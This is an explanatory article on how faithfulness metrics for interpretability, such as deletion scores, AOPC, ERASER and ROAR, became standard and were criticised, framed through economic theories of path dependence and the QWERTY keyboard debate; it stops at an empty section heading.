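# How early benchmark choices shape what counts as progress in interpretability research

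## What are faithfulness metrics, and what would it mean for one to be locked in?

Interpretability is artificial intelligence research that explains how a trained model produces its outputs, in terms of its inputs or its internal workings. A faithfulness metric is a formula that scores how closely such an explanation matches what the model actually does. Researchers first applied these metrics to heatmaps over images, and later to text and the internal parts of language models. Papers often support a new explanation method with a score, so the choice of metric affects which methods the field regards as improvements. An early choice can have lasting effects, though a metric can also last simply because it works. Economists have debated the same ambiguity for about forty years, mostly using typewriter keyboards as the example.

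### Faithful and plausible explanations

A trained model is a computer program that gets its behaviour from examples. A bank that wants to predict which borrowers will default uses a training procedure that adjusts the model's parameters until the outputs fit the records of past loans. Nobody writes the resulting rule down. The bank can inspect every parameter, but these are only numbers, and reading them does not reveal why the model predicted that a particular applicant would default.

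Attribution methods are a common way to explain a model's output. They give each part of the input a score for its importance to that output. For a refused loan, the scores might be 0.6 for missed payments, 0.3 for income and zero for postcode. In the United States, a creditor that refuses a loan must by law tell the applicant its "principal reasons". Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) point out in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that researchers have proposed attribution methods for writing these notices. Suppose a notice lists missed payments when the model relied on the postcode. The applicant may find the notice reasonable, clear the debts, apply again and be refused again.

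That notice is plausible without being faithful. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the process behind the model's prediction. The paper describes a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People trust the answers with better-looking highlights, so they do better at their task, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers. A study of how well people perform with an explanation therefore cannot establish that the explanation is faithful.

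### Why the field needs stand-in measures

Researchers can test an image classifier by comparing its outputs with labels that people wrote, but explanations usually have no such answer key. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Having people mark the words that ought to matter does not help either, because their marks record how a person would decide, while an explanation also has to account for the predictions the model gets wrong.

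Researchers therefore test for things that should be true if an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg sort the tests they found by three underlying assumptions. The first is that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way, so a method that explains two such models differently must be unfaithful. The second is that if two similar inputs get similar outputs, their explanations should be similar too. The third is that some parts of an input matter more than others and contribute independently. On that assumption, a researcher can test an explanation by erasing the parts it ranks highest and seeing whether the output changes, as deletion metrics do. Jacovi and Goldberg do not endorse this third assumption, and they note that researchers mostly use all three to show that a method is *not* faithful. Passing such a test is weaker evidence about a method's faithfulness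 than failing it.

A driving test is like a benchmark, which is a fixed combination of tasks, data, models and metric on which people compare methods. In the driving test, the fixed parts are the route, the car, the manoeuvres and the marking scheme, and people compare drivers. The metric is the rule that turns a drive into a score, such as the number of faults. Construct validity is the extent to which the score measures the intended concept, here safe driving. If examiners always use the same quiet streets and driving schools practise on those streets, the fault count can fall while driving on motorways gets no safer. Educational testing has long faced this problem, and the SAT, used in US college admissions, is a well-known case.

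The concept of faithfulness leaves some choices open. Suppose a model gives a film review a score of 0.90 for being positive, and two rival explanations each name one word as decisive. The score is 0.85 when only the first explanation's word is kept, and 0.80 when only that word is deleted. For the second explanation's word, the scores are 0.60 and 0.50. A metric based on how well the word alone keeps the score up ranks the first explanation higher, because the score falls by 0.05 rather than 0.30. A metric based on how far deleting the word lowers the score ranks the second higher, because the score falls by 0.40 rather than 0.10. Shanklin and colleagues show that three published metrics, including one of each kind, can reverse each other's rankings in this way. They conclude that faithfulness is an incompletely specified relation between explanation and model, and that a metric fills in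 the missing parts. If they are right, two metrics can disagree without either containing an error, and a field that settles on one has also chosen, perhaps without discussing it, what it will mean by "faithful".

### The keyboard and the theory of lock-in

In a path-dependent process, early events limit or steer later outcomes. The economic historian Paul David brought the idea to wide attention with the example of the standard typewriter keyboard. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, David (1985) writes that events far in the past can influence the eventual outcome of such a process, and that some of them may be largely matters of chance.

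David's story begins in 1867, when the Milwaukee printer Christopher Latham Sholes applied for a patent on a machine whose typebars jammed if the typist struck them in quick succession. Sholes rearranged the keys to reduce the jams, and the arms maker Remington took over manufacture in 1873 and completed the QWERTY layout. David estimates that the United States had little more than 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s, and rival designs soon avoided the jamming problem altogether. The home row of one competing keyboard, the "Ideal", had ten letters that can spell over 70 per cent of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of rival machines began to offer QWERTY as well.

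David attributes the result to touch typing, which arrived late in the 1880s and which teachers first adapted to Remington's keyboard. Three features of the system then worked together. First, keyboards and typists' skills had to match, which David calls technical interrelatedness. Second, there were economies of scale: each additional QWERTY machine made QWERTY training more useful, and each trained typist made the machines more attractive to employers. Third, investment was hard to reverse. Retraining typists cost more than changing a machine's keys, so manufacturers adapted machines to people. David concluded that competition had standardized the industry too early "on the wrong system".

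*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) gives a general model of lock-in among technologies that improve as more people adopt them. Adopters arrive one at a time in random order, and half naturally prefer technology A while half prefer B. In a numerical example that the economic historian Douglas Puffert adapts from Arthur in *Path Dependence*, someone who prefers B starts with a payoff of 10 from B and 8 from A, and every ten earlier adoptions of a technology add 1 to its payoff. Once A is more than 20 adoptions ahead, its advantage outweighs the 2-point preference for B, so everyone chooses A and its lead only grows. Until one technology has that large a lead, each arrival moves the lead up or down by one with equal probability. One technology is certain to lock in eventually, but nobody can know in advance which, although a lead of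 ten already gives A about a three in four chance of being the one.

This outcome is unpredictable but not especially bad, since neither technology is best for everyone. Arthur's other case, in which everyone has the same payoffs, is more worrying. A's payoff starts at 10 and rises by 1 with every ten adoptions, while B's starts at 4 and rises by 3. B would match A after thirty adoptions, and after ninety its payoff would be 31, compared with A's 19. But each newcomer compares only the current payoffs, so nobody ever adopts B. A new faithfulness metric could be in a position like B's if it becomes useful only once many groups have published scores on it.

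Two economists, Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, disputed this. *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) found "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY is inferior to the keyboard that August Dvorak patented in the 1930s. David had relied on wartime US Navy experiments in which the cost of retraining typists on Dvorak's layout was recovered within ten days. Liebowitz and Margolis eventually found a copy of the Navy report and described it in *Typing Errors* (Reason, 1996). Fourteen typists retrained on Dvorak had improved by 75 per cent, and eighteen retrained on QWERTY by 28 per cent. But the report measured the Dvorak group from its first test to its last, and the QWERTY group from the average of its first four tests to the average of its last four. Averaging the first four tests alone cut the measured QWERTY gain by almost half. Dvorak, who owned the patent, reportedly ran the experiment himself.

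A later trial for the US government, by Earle Strong, favored QWERTY instead. Ten typists needed well over 25 days of training, at four hours a day, to match their old QWERTY speeds on Dvorak. With further training, they improved more slowly than ten matched typists who had stayed with QWERTY.

So the most famous example of lock-in rests on a poor measurement of which option was better, though history may still have played a part. Puffert observes that Liebowitz and Margolis never addressed David's mechanism, the typing schools that taught touch typing on QWERTY first. He also cites an estimate by the ergonomist Donald Norman that QWERTY is about 10 per cent less efficient than the alternatives, but accepts that changing keyboards would cost more than it gained. Based on the evidence in his survey, the original choice may well have been path dependent, but the loss seems to have been much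 smaller than David's sources suggested.

Liebowitz and Margolis also argued from theory, as Puffert explains, that people who can foresee that B will be better have a reason to act on it, and that an owner of B can sell below cost at first and recover the money later. They therefore speak of market failure only in cases of what they call third-degree path dependence, in which people could have remedied an inferior outcome at a reasonable cost and did not. They doubt that real examples exist. Laboratory evidence gives them some support. In 2009 experiments reported in Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021), Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan found no case in which participants kept using an inferior product. But the ownership argument applies poorly to research metrics. Arthur assumed technologies that nobody owns or promotes, and a published formula is close to being one. Its inventors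 may gain citations from its success, but they cannot sell it at a loss to win early users.

Britain's small coal wagons may be a better example of costly persistence than QWERTY. Puffert reports research by the historian Peter Scott, who estimated that larger wagons would have cut railway operating costs by about 56 per cent. But the railways would have saved little until they had replaced a large share of the old wagons. Collieries owned many of these, and regulation protected the owners. Each party could see that larger wagons were better, but none could profitably switch alone. The small wagons lasted until the government nationalized the railways and the coal industry after the Second World War.

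### A field choosing between two metrics

We can use a smaller model to ask how strong the feedback must be. Two metrics, A and B, start with one paper each. Each new paper uses one of them, with probability proportional to the number of earlier papers that used it. Mathematicians call this a Pólya urn, and David used a generalized version to describe the keyboard market.

The first new paper is equally likely to use either metric. If it uses A, then A has two papers out of three, and the next paper uses A with probability 2/3. If that happens too, the probability rises to 3/4. The chance that all three of the first new papers use A is therefore 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4, or one in four. The chances that exactly two, one or none of them use A are also one in four each. Similarly, by the time there are 100 papers in total, the number using A is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 99. Each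 metric's share gradually settles at a level determined entirely by chance.

Now let the pull be stronger, with probabilities proportional to the *square* of past use.

| Papers so far (A, B) | Chance that the next paper uses A, proportional pull | Chance that the next paper uses A, squared pull |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2, 1 | 67% | 80% |
| 3, 1 | 75% | 90% |
| 4, 1 | 80% | 94% |

In the long run, the metric used in the first new paper has about a 54 per cent chance of being used in every later paper under the squared pull, and zero chance under the proportional pull.

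An argument in *The Onset of Dominance in Balls-in-Bins Processes with Feedback* (Oliveira, 2018) shows why. Let f(n) be the pull of a metric that has n papers, and suppose each metric has its own clock, with a random wait before its next paper that averages 1/f(n). The clock that rings first determines which metric gets the next paper, which reproduces the adoption rule exactly. Under the squared pull, the average waits are 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, which add up to only about 1.64. Each metric, on its own, would collect an unlimited number of papers in a finite time, so once one metric does, its rival never gains another paper. Under the proportional pull, the waits are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Their sum grows without limit, so both metrics keep gaining papers. *Fixation of leadership in non-Markovian growth processes* (2024) states that, in general, monopoly is certain if the sum of 1/f(n) is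 finite and has probability zero otherwise.

Luck alone can make a real publication record look like a monopoly. Under the proportional pull, there is about a one in five chance that one of the two metrics has at least 90 of the first 100 papers. A strong pull can also take a while to show in the record, since Oliveira finds that a clear leader may emerge only slowly, though it is then likely to stay ahead. The model also leaves out the quality of the metrics, while real researchers have reasons for choosing one, and sometimes good ones.

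### Three tests of lock-in

Lock-in is path dependence strong enough that a choice persists because switching is hard, even when people know of better options. Wide use alone doesn't establish lock-in. A metric used in 80 per cent of papers may have won on merit, by luck when there was only weak pressure to follow earlier choices, or because that pressure was strong enough to make its rivals impractical. To distinguish lock-in from the other two explanations, the metric's history has to pass three tests.

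1. The early choice could have gone otherwise. Researchers must have had a workable alternative at the time, and something other than a clear difference in quality must have decided between them: convenience, say, or which group released its code first. Organization theorists call this contingency, and *Path Dependence or Path Creation?* (2017) identifies it, along with self-reinforcement, as central to one attempt to define path dependence strictly. If several groups arrived independently at the same metric because it was the obvious thing to measure, the case for lock-in is already weak.

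2. A feedback raised the cost of switching. Sydow, Schreyögg and Koch (2009), in *Organizational Path Dependence*, put self-reinforcing mechanisms of this sort at the centre of their account of how organizations get stuck. In research the mechanism might be comparability. An author who uses the established metric can copy earlier scores into a table, while an author who prefers a new one has to run all the earlier methods again and persuade reviewers that the result means something. But a paper can report two metrics side by side, often for little more than the price of some extra computing, whereas an office in 1895 had to buy one keyboard or the other. Growing popularity is therefore not enough. The evidence has to show that leaving the old metric became more expensive.

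3. The metric persisted after a better option was known. The Navy report is a warning about how much care the word "better" needs, and for faithfulness the difficulty is worse, because ranking two metrics requires some standard independent of both. Researchers can get part of the way with planted ground truth, a mechanism that they deliberately build into a test model so that they know the correct explanation in advance. Timing matters as well. Continued use in the year or two after a criticism appears may only mean that the news is travelling slowly. The telling case is one in which researchers know about both the flaw and the alternative, and keep the old metric because of what a change would cost them.

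## How did deleting parts of the input become the standard test of an explanation?

Heatmaps colour each pixel of an image by its importance to a classifier's output. When researchers began choosing a metric for heatmaps in 2015, they already had several attribution methods that drew them, but they mostly judged the results by eye. By 2020 the most common way to test whether an explanation was faithful was to delete the parts of the input it ranked as important and see how the model's output changed. Researchers used this test first on images and then on text.

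### Pixel flipping

Bach, Binder and colleagues needed a way to test their own attribution method, usually called LRP, which they described in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2015). LRP starts from the classifier's score for a class, such as "this is a 3", and passes that score back through the network one layer at a time. Each neuron divides what it receives among the neurons that fed it, in proportion to what they contributed. The total stays the same at every layer, so the pixels' relevance scores add up to the classifier's score.

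They tried it on a network that read handwritten digits with 99.2 per cent accuracy. White pixels had the value −1 and black pixels the value 1, so multiplying a pixel by −1 flipped its colour. The network's score for the correct digit fell sharply when they flipped the pixels with the highest LRP scores first, and much more slowly when they began with pixels whose LRP scores were close to zero. Flipping the top-scoring pixels of a 3 turned it into an 8.

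That last result shows why they did not just check whether the heatmap covered the digit. The blank space on the left of a 3 is evidence that it is a 3, because strokes there would make it an 8. A test that counted only the inked pixels as correct would penalize a heatmap for highlighting the blank ones, even if the network relied on them.

Bach and colleagues called the test "semi-quantitative" and admitted that using digits mildly biased it towards their method. They also expected trouble with photographs, where pixels can't simply be flipped. They noted that a grey box hides a flower well, but not a grey road or a koala's fur.

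### From pixels to regions

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended pixel flipping to colour photographs. They believed that nobody had yet raised the question of how to evaluate heatmaps objectively. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Use the heatmap to rank the regions of an image from most to least relevant.
2. Replace the most relevant region, a square of 9×9 pixels, with random colours.
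3. Run the classifier on the altered image and record how far the score for the original class has fallen.
4. Replace the next region, leaving the earlier replacements in place, and continue until L regions have gone.
5. Average the falls over all the steps, and then over all the images.

They called the result the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC. For one image, it is

AOPC = 1/(L + 1) × [ (f(x₀) − f(x₀)) + (f(x₀) − f(x₁)) + … + (f(x₀) − f(x_L)) ]

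Here f is the classifier's score for the class, x₀ is the original image, and x₁ to x_L are the images after one to L replacements. The average is over L + 1 terms because it includes the first, which is always zero.

Suppose a classifier gives a photograph a score of 0.9 for "dog", and the score drops to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 as the three regions a heatmap ranks highest are deleted in turn. The falls from the original score are 0, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7, so the AOPC is 1.7 ÷ 4, or 0.425. A poor heatmap ranks less important regions highest, and the scores are 0.9, 0.85, 0.8 and 0.7, which gives an AOPC of only about 0.09. The order of the regions also matters. A heatmap that produces scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2 ends at the same score as the first one but has an AOPC of 0.275, because an early fall counts again at every later step.

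Samek and colleagues chose random colours because they considered a region relevant if replacing its contents in arbitrary ways lowered the score. They did not want the result to depend on one specialized way of removing information. They repeated the process ten times to reduce the effect of chance.

They then used 5,040 images from each of three datasets. ILSVRC2012 mostly shows objects, while SUN397 and MIT Places show scenes. They replaced 100 regions of each image, covering 15.7 per cent of its area, and compared LRP with a random ordering and two older methods, sensitivity maps and deconvolution. Sensitivity maps show how strongly a tiny change in each pixel would alter the output. Deconvolution sends the output back through the network in a way designed to undo the network's operations.

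LRP had the highest AOPC on all three datasets, and deconvolution came second. On SUN397, the sensitivity maps did worse than the random ordering. Samek and colleagues attributed this to the classifier's training on MIT Places, which they said made its response to tiny changes in SUN397 images unreliable.

All five had also helped to create LRP, and their team had applied for a patent on relevance scores for neural networks. They denied that the test favoured their own method, writing that LRP "does not artificially benefit" from it. They argued that the test assumes only that a good heatmap ranks pixels by their relevance to the classification, which is independent of LRP's rule that the total relevance must stay constant. They also said the set-up was slightly unfavourable to LRP, which they had designed for classifiers whose output is zero when they are most uncertain but had tested on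 other researchers' unmodified classifiers.

This is a good answer to the charge that they had built LRP's formula into the score. But a test can also favour a method by what it measures. Samek and colleagues themselves wrote that sensitivity analysis addresses a slightly different problem. A sensitivity map of a car shows which changes would make the image more or less car-like, whereas an LRP heatmap shows which parts of the image support classifying it as a car. AOPC gives higher scores to heatmaps that provide the second kind of information, so anyone who adopted it as a general measure of heatmap quality was also assuming that this is the information heatmaps should provide.

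### The deletion and insertion scores of RISE

Deletion also became a way of producing explanations. In *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (2017), Fong and Vedaldi describe a "deletion game", in which a program searches for the smallest part of an image whose removal makes the class score fall sharply. In the "preservation game", it searches for the smallest part that must be kept for the score to stay high.

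A year later, *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) proposed two similar scores. For the deletion score, a program removes pixels in order of importance until none are left, and plots the class probability against the fraction removed. The score is the area under that curve, so lower is better. For the insertion score, the program starts from a blurred copy of the image and restores the most important pixels first. A good heatmap brings the probability back quickly, so higher is better.

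The deletion score is roughly the starting class score minus the AOPC, so lower is better. In the dog example, the four class scores of the good heatmap average 0.475, which is the starting score of 0.9 minus the AOPC of 0.425. In practice, RISE's procedure differs in that it continues until the image is blank and fills the gaps with a constant value instead of noise.

Petsiuk and colleagues chose separate fills for the insertion and deletion scores. A classifier may mistake an oval patch on a plain background for a balloon, they explained, so for insertion they used a blurred background with no sharp edges. Blurring did not work for deletion, because a good classifier can infer what is in a small blurred patch from its surroundings. These reasons are sensible, but they show how much of the metric was a matter of judgement. A central objection to deletion was later that it creates unnatural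 images.

The RISE paper also introduces an attribution method of the same name. The method hides random parts of an image thousands of times and records the class probability each time. A pixel counts as important if the probability tends to be high when that pixel is visible. On ImageNet photographs and the ResNet50 network, RISE had a deletion score of 0.108 and an insertion score of 0.727. LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the classifier's behaviour around one input, came closest on both, with 0.122 and 0.694.

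As in 2015, a new method had won on a metric its own inventors had introduced. This time the method and the metric also worked similarly, since RISE finds important pixels by hiding parts of the image and the deletion score checks them the same way. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, call this resemblance "no accident", because many attribution methods measure importance by observing how the output changes on parts of the input. That does not make the comparison unfair, but such a method is more similar to the test than one that calculates importance from the network's internal values.

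Petsiuk and colleagues also tested RISE with the pointing game, in which a heatmap scores a hit if its highest point lies inside a box that a person has drawn around the object. With ResNet50, an older method called CAM beat RISE on both photo collections, by 90.6 to 88.9 per cent on one and 58.4 to 55.6 per cent on the other. With a second network, RISE beat every method it was compared with.

They argued that the automatic scores were more trustworthy because leaving people out of the evaluation made it better reflect how the classifier makes decisions. For example, if a classifier recognizes cars partly by the road beneath them, a faithful heatmap will highlight the road, but the pointing game will count that as a miss. They added that automatic evaluation saved time and resources.

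RISE cites Fong and Vedaldi but neither of the 2015 papers on pixel flipping and AOPC. This does not prove that Petsiuk and colleagues arrived at deletion independently, since researchers can pick up an idea without citing its source, but it counts against the view that everyone copied one early choice. Deleting something to see whether it mattered is an obvious experiment, and different groups could have thought of it separately.

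Later papers adopted the RISE scores by name. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020) applied both to systems that locate objects in a picture, measuring the fall in a similarity score instead of a class probability. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) concentrated on deletion and moved insertion to an appendix. One stated reason was that metrics like insertion were less common in the literature. Another was that insertion explores images close to the blank starting point, while deletion explores images close to the original. In the appendix, RISE beat the paper's new method on insertion. By 2023, *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* called both scores "widely used" and trained classifiers directly to do well on them.

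### ERASER and the move to text

In language research, a 2007 paper on text classification had already made "contrast examples" by cutting the supporting evidence out of documents. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) combined that idea with the averaging that Samek and colleagues had used for images.

"ERASER: A Benchmark to Evaluate Rationalized NLP Models" argued that it was hard to compare methods for explaining language models, or to track progress, because researchers used different datasets and metrics. It put seven existing datasets into one format. The tasks included judging film reviews, checking factual claims and using clinical trial reports to determine whether a treatment had an effect. Each example had a label and a rationale, which consisted of the passages a person had marked as supporting the label. In some datasets, people had marked only enough evidence to justify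 the answer, so the team paid for new annotations that marked all of it. Medical doctors annotated the clinical trial reports.

ERASER has two metrics for faithfulness. Let m(x) be the probability that the model gives to its predicted class for a text x, and let r be the words that an explanation picks out. Then

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness, because the model relied on the words it selects, and low sufficiency, because the model relied on little else. In the earlier example of a film review with two rival explanations, the first has a comprehensiveness of 0.10 and a sufficiency of 0.05, and the second has 0.40 and 0.30. The second is therefore better on comprehensiveness and the first is better on sufficiency. Shanklin and colleagues found this kind of reversal.

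Many attribution methods score every word instead of selecting some, so ERASER needs a cut-off. DeYoung and colleagues took as many of the top-scoring words as people had marked on average in each dataset. Human judgement therefore affected even the faithfulness metrics, though only through the length of the explanation. In a second version, also named AOPC, they deleted the top-scoring 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of words and averaged the falls. Using percentages made the scores comparable between datasets whose average text length ranged from 16 to 4,761 tokens (words or pieces of words).

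DeYoung and colleagues used the human rationales mainly to measure plausibility separately. On film reviews, they compared LIME with attention weights, the weights a model gives to different words as it combines them. Attention agreed better with people, scoring 0.42 against LIME's 0.28 on a scale where 1 is perfect. LIME scored higher on comprehensiveness, with 0.19 against 0.13 for attention and 0.06 for a random choice of words. Attention agreed better with people on five of the seven datasets, while LIME had the higher comprehensiveness on all seven. A researcher who had only the human rationales would usually have preferred attention. If comprehensiveness does measure faithfulness, that would have been the kind of mistake Jacovi and Goldberg had warned about.

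DeYoung and colleagues wanted ERASER to last, inspired by the "stickiness" of GLUE, a popular benchmark for language understanding. Yet they described their metrics as a starting point and did not claim that they were the best available. They preferred "results board" to "leaderboard" because they did not want to privilege any one metric, and they released the test data publicly partly because they did not consider the question of the correct metrics settled. They did the most to standardize deletion for text, but they were inviting others to replace it. Researchers later applied the same idea inside language models, disabling internal components instead of deleting words.

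### The alternatives and what they cost

Deletion was one of many automatic tests of explanations. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, reviewed 361 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced, applied or evaluated an explanation method, and listed the papers that used each automatic test. The table shows the number of entries for five of these tests, and a paper can appear in more than one row.

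| Test | What a researcher needs | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the explanation with an expected one | Human markings or other expert knowledge | 62 |
| Delete or add inputs in order of importance | Only the model, its inputs and the explanation | 31 |
| Use artificial data with a known rule | A purpose-built dataset and a model that has learned the rule | 18 |
| Explain a transparent model | A model simple enough to read directly | 7 |
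| Randomize the model's parameters | A scrambled copy of the model | 5 |

The most common test in the table measures plausibility. Deletion was clearly the most common test of faithfulness, but only about one paper in twelve used it in this step-by-step form. A third of the papers that introduced a new method gave only illustrative examples. So deletion was "standard" in 2020 only in the sense that it ranked first among faithfulness tests, since its share of the literature was small.

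With artificial data, researchers can decide in advance what a correct explanation should show. In one case that Nauta and colleagues describe, researchers generated pictures of flowers in which only the colour of one part distinguished the classes, so a correct heatmap had to highlight that part. But someone has to build the dataset and check that the model has learned the intended rule, and the result applies to a model trained on artificial flowers, not to the model people want to understand.

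Adebayo and colleagues introduced a check that randomizes a network's parameters and takes about as little compute as deletion. If a heatmap looks the same after the randomization, it cannot be showing what the network had learned. However, a heatmap that changes may still be wrong. The check can expose a bad method, but it is poorly suited to ranking several that pass. Deletion gives every method a score, which a paper introducing a new method usually needs to show an improvement.

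The most ambitious alternative was to test explanations on people. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) distinguished three levels of evaluation. At the most demanding level, people do a real task, such as doctors making diagnoses, and researchers measure whether the explanation helps them find errors or learn new facts. Researchers should also compare the explanation with ones written by other people. At the next level, ordinary volunteers do a simplified task, such as using an input and an explanation to predict the model's output, or saying what change would make the model give a different answer. The third level, which includes deletion metrics, replaces people with a formula that stands in for the quality of the explanation.

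Doshi-Velez and Kim saw the appeal of such formulas, since experiments with people take time and money and often need approval from an ethics board, which may be more than a machine learning researcher can manage. But they thought formulas were most appropriate after such experiments had validated the kind of model or measure in question. To connect the levels, they proposed a large table of real tasks and explanation methods, with each cell showing how well a method worked for a task. They conceded that filling in the table would be expensive.

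Neither Samek and colleagues nor Petsiuk and colleagues validated their metrics in this way. By their own reasoning they did not need to, because they wanted to know what the classifier relied on, not what people found helpful. That is a good argument against judging explanations by boxes drawn around objects, but it is weaker against the prediction task, in which a volunteer succeeds only by matching the *model's* output, whether or not it is correct. Success at that task would not prove that an explanation is faithful, as Jacovi and Goldberg's example of misleading highlights showed. But the task would have tested whether anyone can use the explanation, which deletion metrics do not measure.

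Deletion tests were much easier to run than tests that need volunteers, annotators or a new dataset, and they work on a classifier that somebody else has already trained. Samek and colleagues needed about 36 hours on one 20-core workstation to test two ways of altering their images. ERASER's simplest scores take three runs of the model per text: one on the whole text, one without the explanation's words and one with only those words. DeYoung and colleagues pointed out that this takes less computation than measures that delete each token separately, which would need thousands of runs for an average clinical trial report.

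Tests with people stayed uncommon. Nauta and colleagues found a user study in 22 per cent of the papers that introduced a method, and this share barely changed over the years they covered. Fewer than a quarter of those studies involved experts in the relevant field. For language models, *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) reported that researchers rarely ran tests in real applications, because such tests were slow and each applied to only one use. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) found human tests in 0.7 per cent of papers from the previous decade. Some of the gap between the two figures probably arises because the 2025 paper covered the wider literature, while Nauta and colleagues looked only at twelve leading conferences.

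## What was found wrong with deletion metrics, and did researchers stop using them?

Deletion tests take little compute because they reuse an already trained classifier. But that classifier was trained on whole photographs and is tested on photographs full of grey patches or coloured noise. If its score falls, the patches may have covered something it relied on, or they may have made the image unlike its training data. Fong and Vedaldi raised this problem in 2017, when they proposed their deletion game. Other researchers have since documented several more faults, but deletion has stayed in use.

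### Unfamiliar images

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how much the unfamiliarity matters. Their network classified 76.68 per cent of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly, but only 0.5 per cent when they replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels with the average colour. New networks trained from scratch on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53 per cent. The remaining tenth of the pixels evidently held most of the information a network needs, so lost information cannot account for most of the original drop.

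Their remedy was to build retraining into the test, which they called ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

1. Use an attribution method to draw a heatmap for every training image and every test image.
2. Replace the pixels that each heatmap ranks highest with the average colour. Do this separately for the top 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered training images, and measure their accuracy on the altered test images.
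4. Compare the methods. The lower the accuracy, the better the heatmaps were at finding the informative pixels.

Hooker and colleagues first compared deletion with and without retraining on artificial data, where they knew that only 4 of 16 features carried any information. They deliberately ranked the useless features as most important. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they deleted the useless features, so the worst possible ranking looked like a good one. With retraining, accuracy did not fall until they had deleted all the useless features, 75 per cent of the total, and began deleting the informative ones.

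They then tested 18 methods and variants on three collections of photographs. Three popular methods did worse than a random ranking of pixels on every collection and at every level of deletion. One was the plain gradient, which produces the sensitivity maps that Samek and colleagues had tested. The others were integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a black image to the real one, and guided backpropagation, which blocks negative signals passing back through the network. None beat a simple edge detector, which finds outlines without using the classifier. Yet all three seemed to work when Hooker and colleagues ran the deletion test without retraining.

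Two other methods, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did far better than random. Both add noise to an image many times and combine the resulting heatmaps. SmoothGrad-Squared averages their squares, and VarGrad takes their variance. Ordinary SmoothGrad, which averages the heatmaps directly, was no better than random.

### Objections to retraining

ROAR scores a heatmap by the accuracy of newly trained networks, which the heatmap does not explain. For the earlier classifier that recognizes cars by the road beneath them, a faithful heatmap highlights the road. ROAR deletes the road from every image and trains new networks, which learn to use wheels and windows instead. Their accuracy hardly falls, so the faithful heatmap gets a poor score. Hsia and colleagues object that the retrained model is no longer the one people wanted to explain. *GANMEX* (2020), which used both ROAR and AOPC, describes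 ROAR as more of a guide to the key features of a dataset than to a particular model.

Hooker and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They argued that if accuracy drops, the deleted pixels very probably mattered to the original network too. If accuracy does not drop, the pixels may have been useless, or other pixels may have carried the same information. They hoped to detect such redundancy by deleting more and more of the image and looking for a sudden fall in accuracy. By this reasoning, a good ROAR score is stronger evidence for a heatmap than a bad score is against it, so the failure of the three popular methods counts less against them than it first appears.

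A good score can also result from the shape of the deleted area. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) compared two ways of deleting half of each bird photograph without using the classifier. Retrained networks reached 71 per cent accuracy when the deleted pixels were scattered at random, but 28 per cent when they formed a randomly placed rectangle. Deleting a rectangle destroys more information because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, so the pixels left between scattered deletions can stand in for the missing ones.

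This suggested a way to raise a ROAR score without improving the explanation. Song and colleagues blurred the heatmaps before using them, which makes the deleted areas more compact. Blurring uses no information about the classifier, so it cannot add any to the heatmap. But it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons across three datasets, and a second smoothing method improved it in 74. Some of the differences were small. The results were similar for ROAD, a 2022 variant of ROAR that removes pixels differently.

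Their paper also proves that this can happen, using two-pixel images whose label depends only on the first pixel. One heatmap ranks the first pixel highest for some models and the second pixel highest for others, so it reveals something about the model. A fixed heatmap that always ranks the first pixel highest reveals nothing about the model, but it gets a better ROAR score because deleting its top pixel always removes the information that determines the label.

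Hooker and colleagues had noticed that their two best methods tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed scattered pixels, so the shape of the deleted areas may explain part of the two methods' success. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already reported weak evidence of this. Two rival methods with smoother heatmaps did slightly better on ROAR than the paper's own method, but smoothing that method's heatmaps too nearly closed the gap.

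Retraining also gave up the main attraction of deletion, which is that it needs little computation. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compared eight methods at five levels of deletion, with three training runs for each combination, or 120 runs for one dataset. It reports ROAR only for CIFAR-10, a collection of very small images, because so many runs on ImageNet were infeasible. The 2021 paper on fine-grained explanation limited ROAR to CIFAR-10 for the same reason. It acknowledges that insertion and deletion scores may reflect the model's unfamiliarity with altered images, but still reports them.

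### Heatmaps that ignore the model

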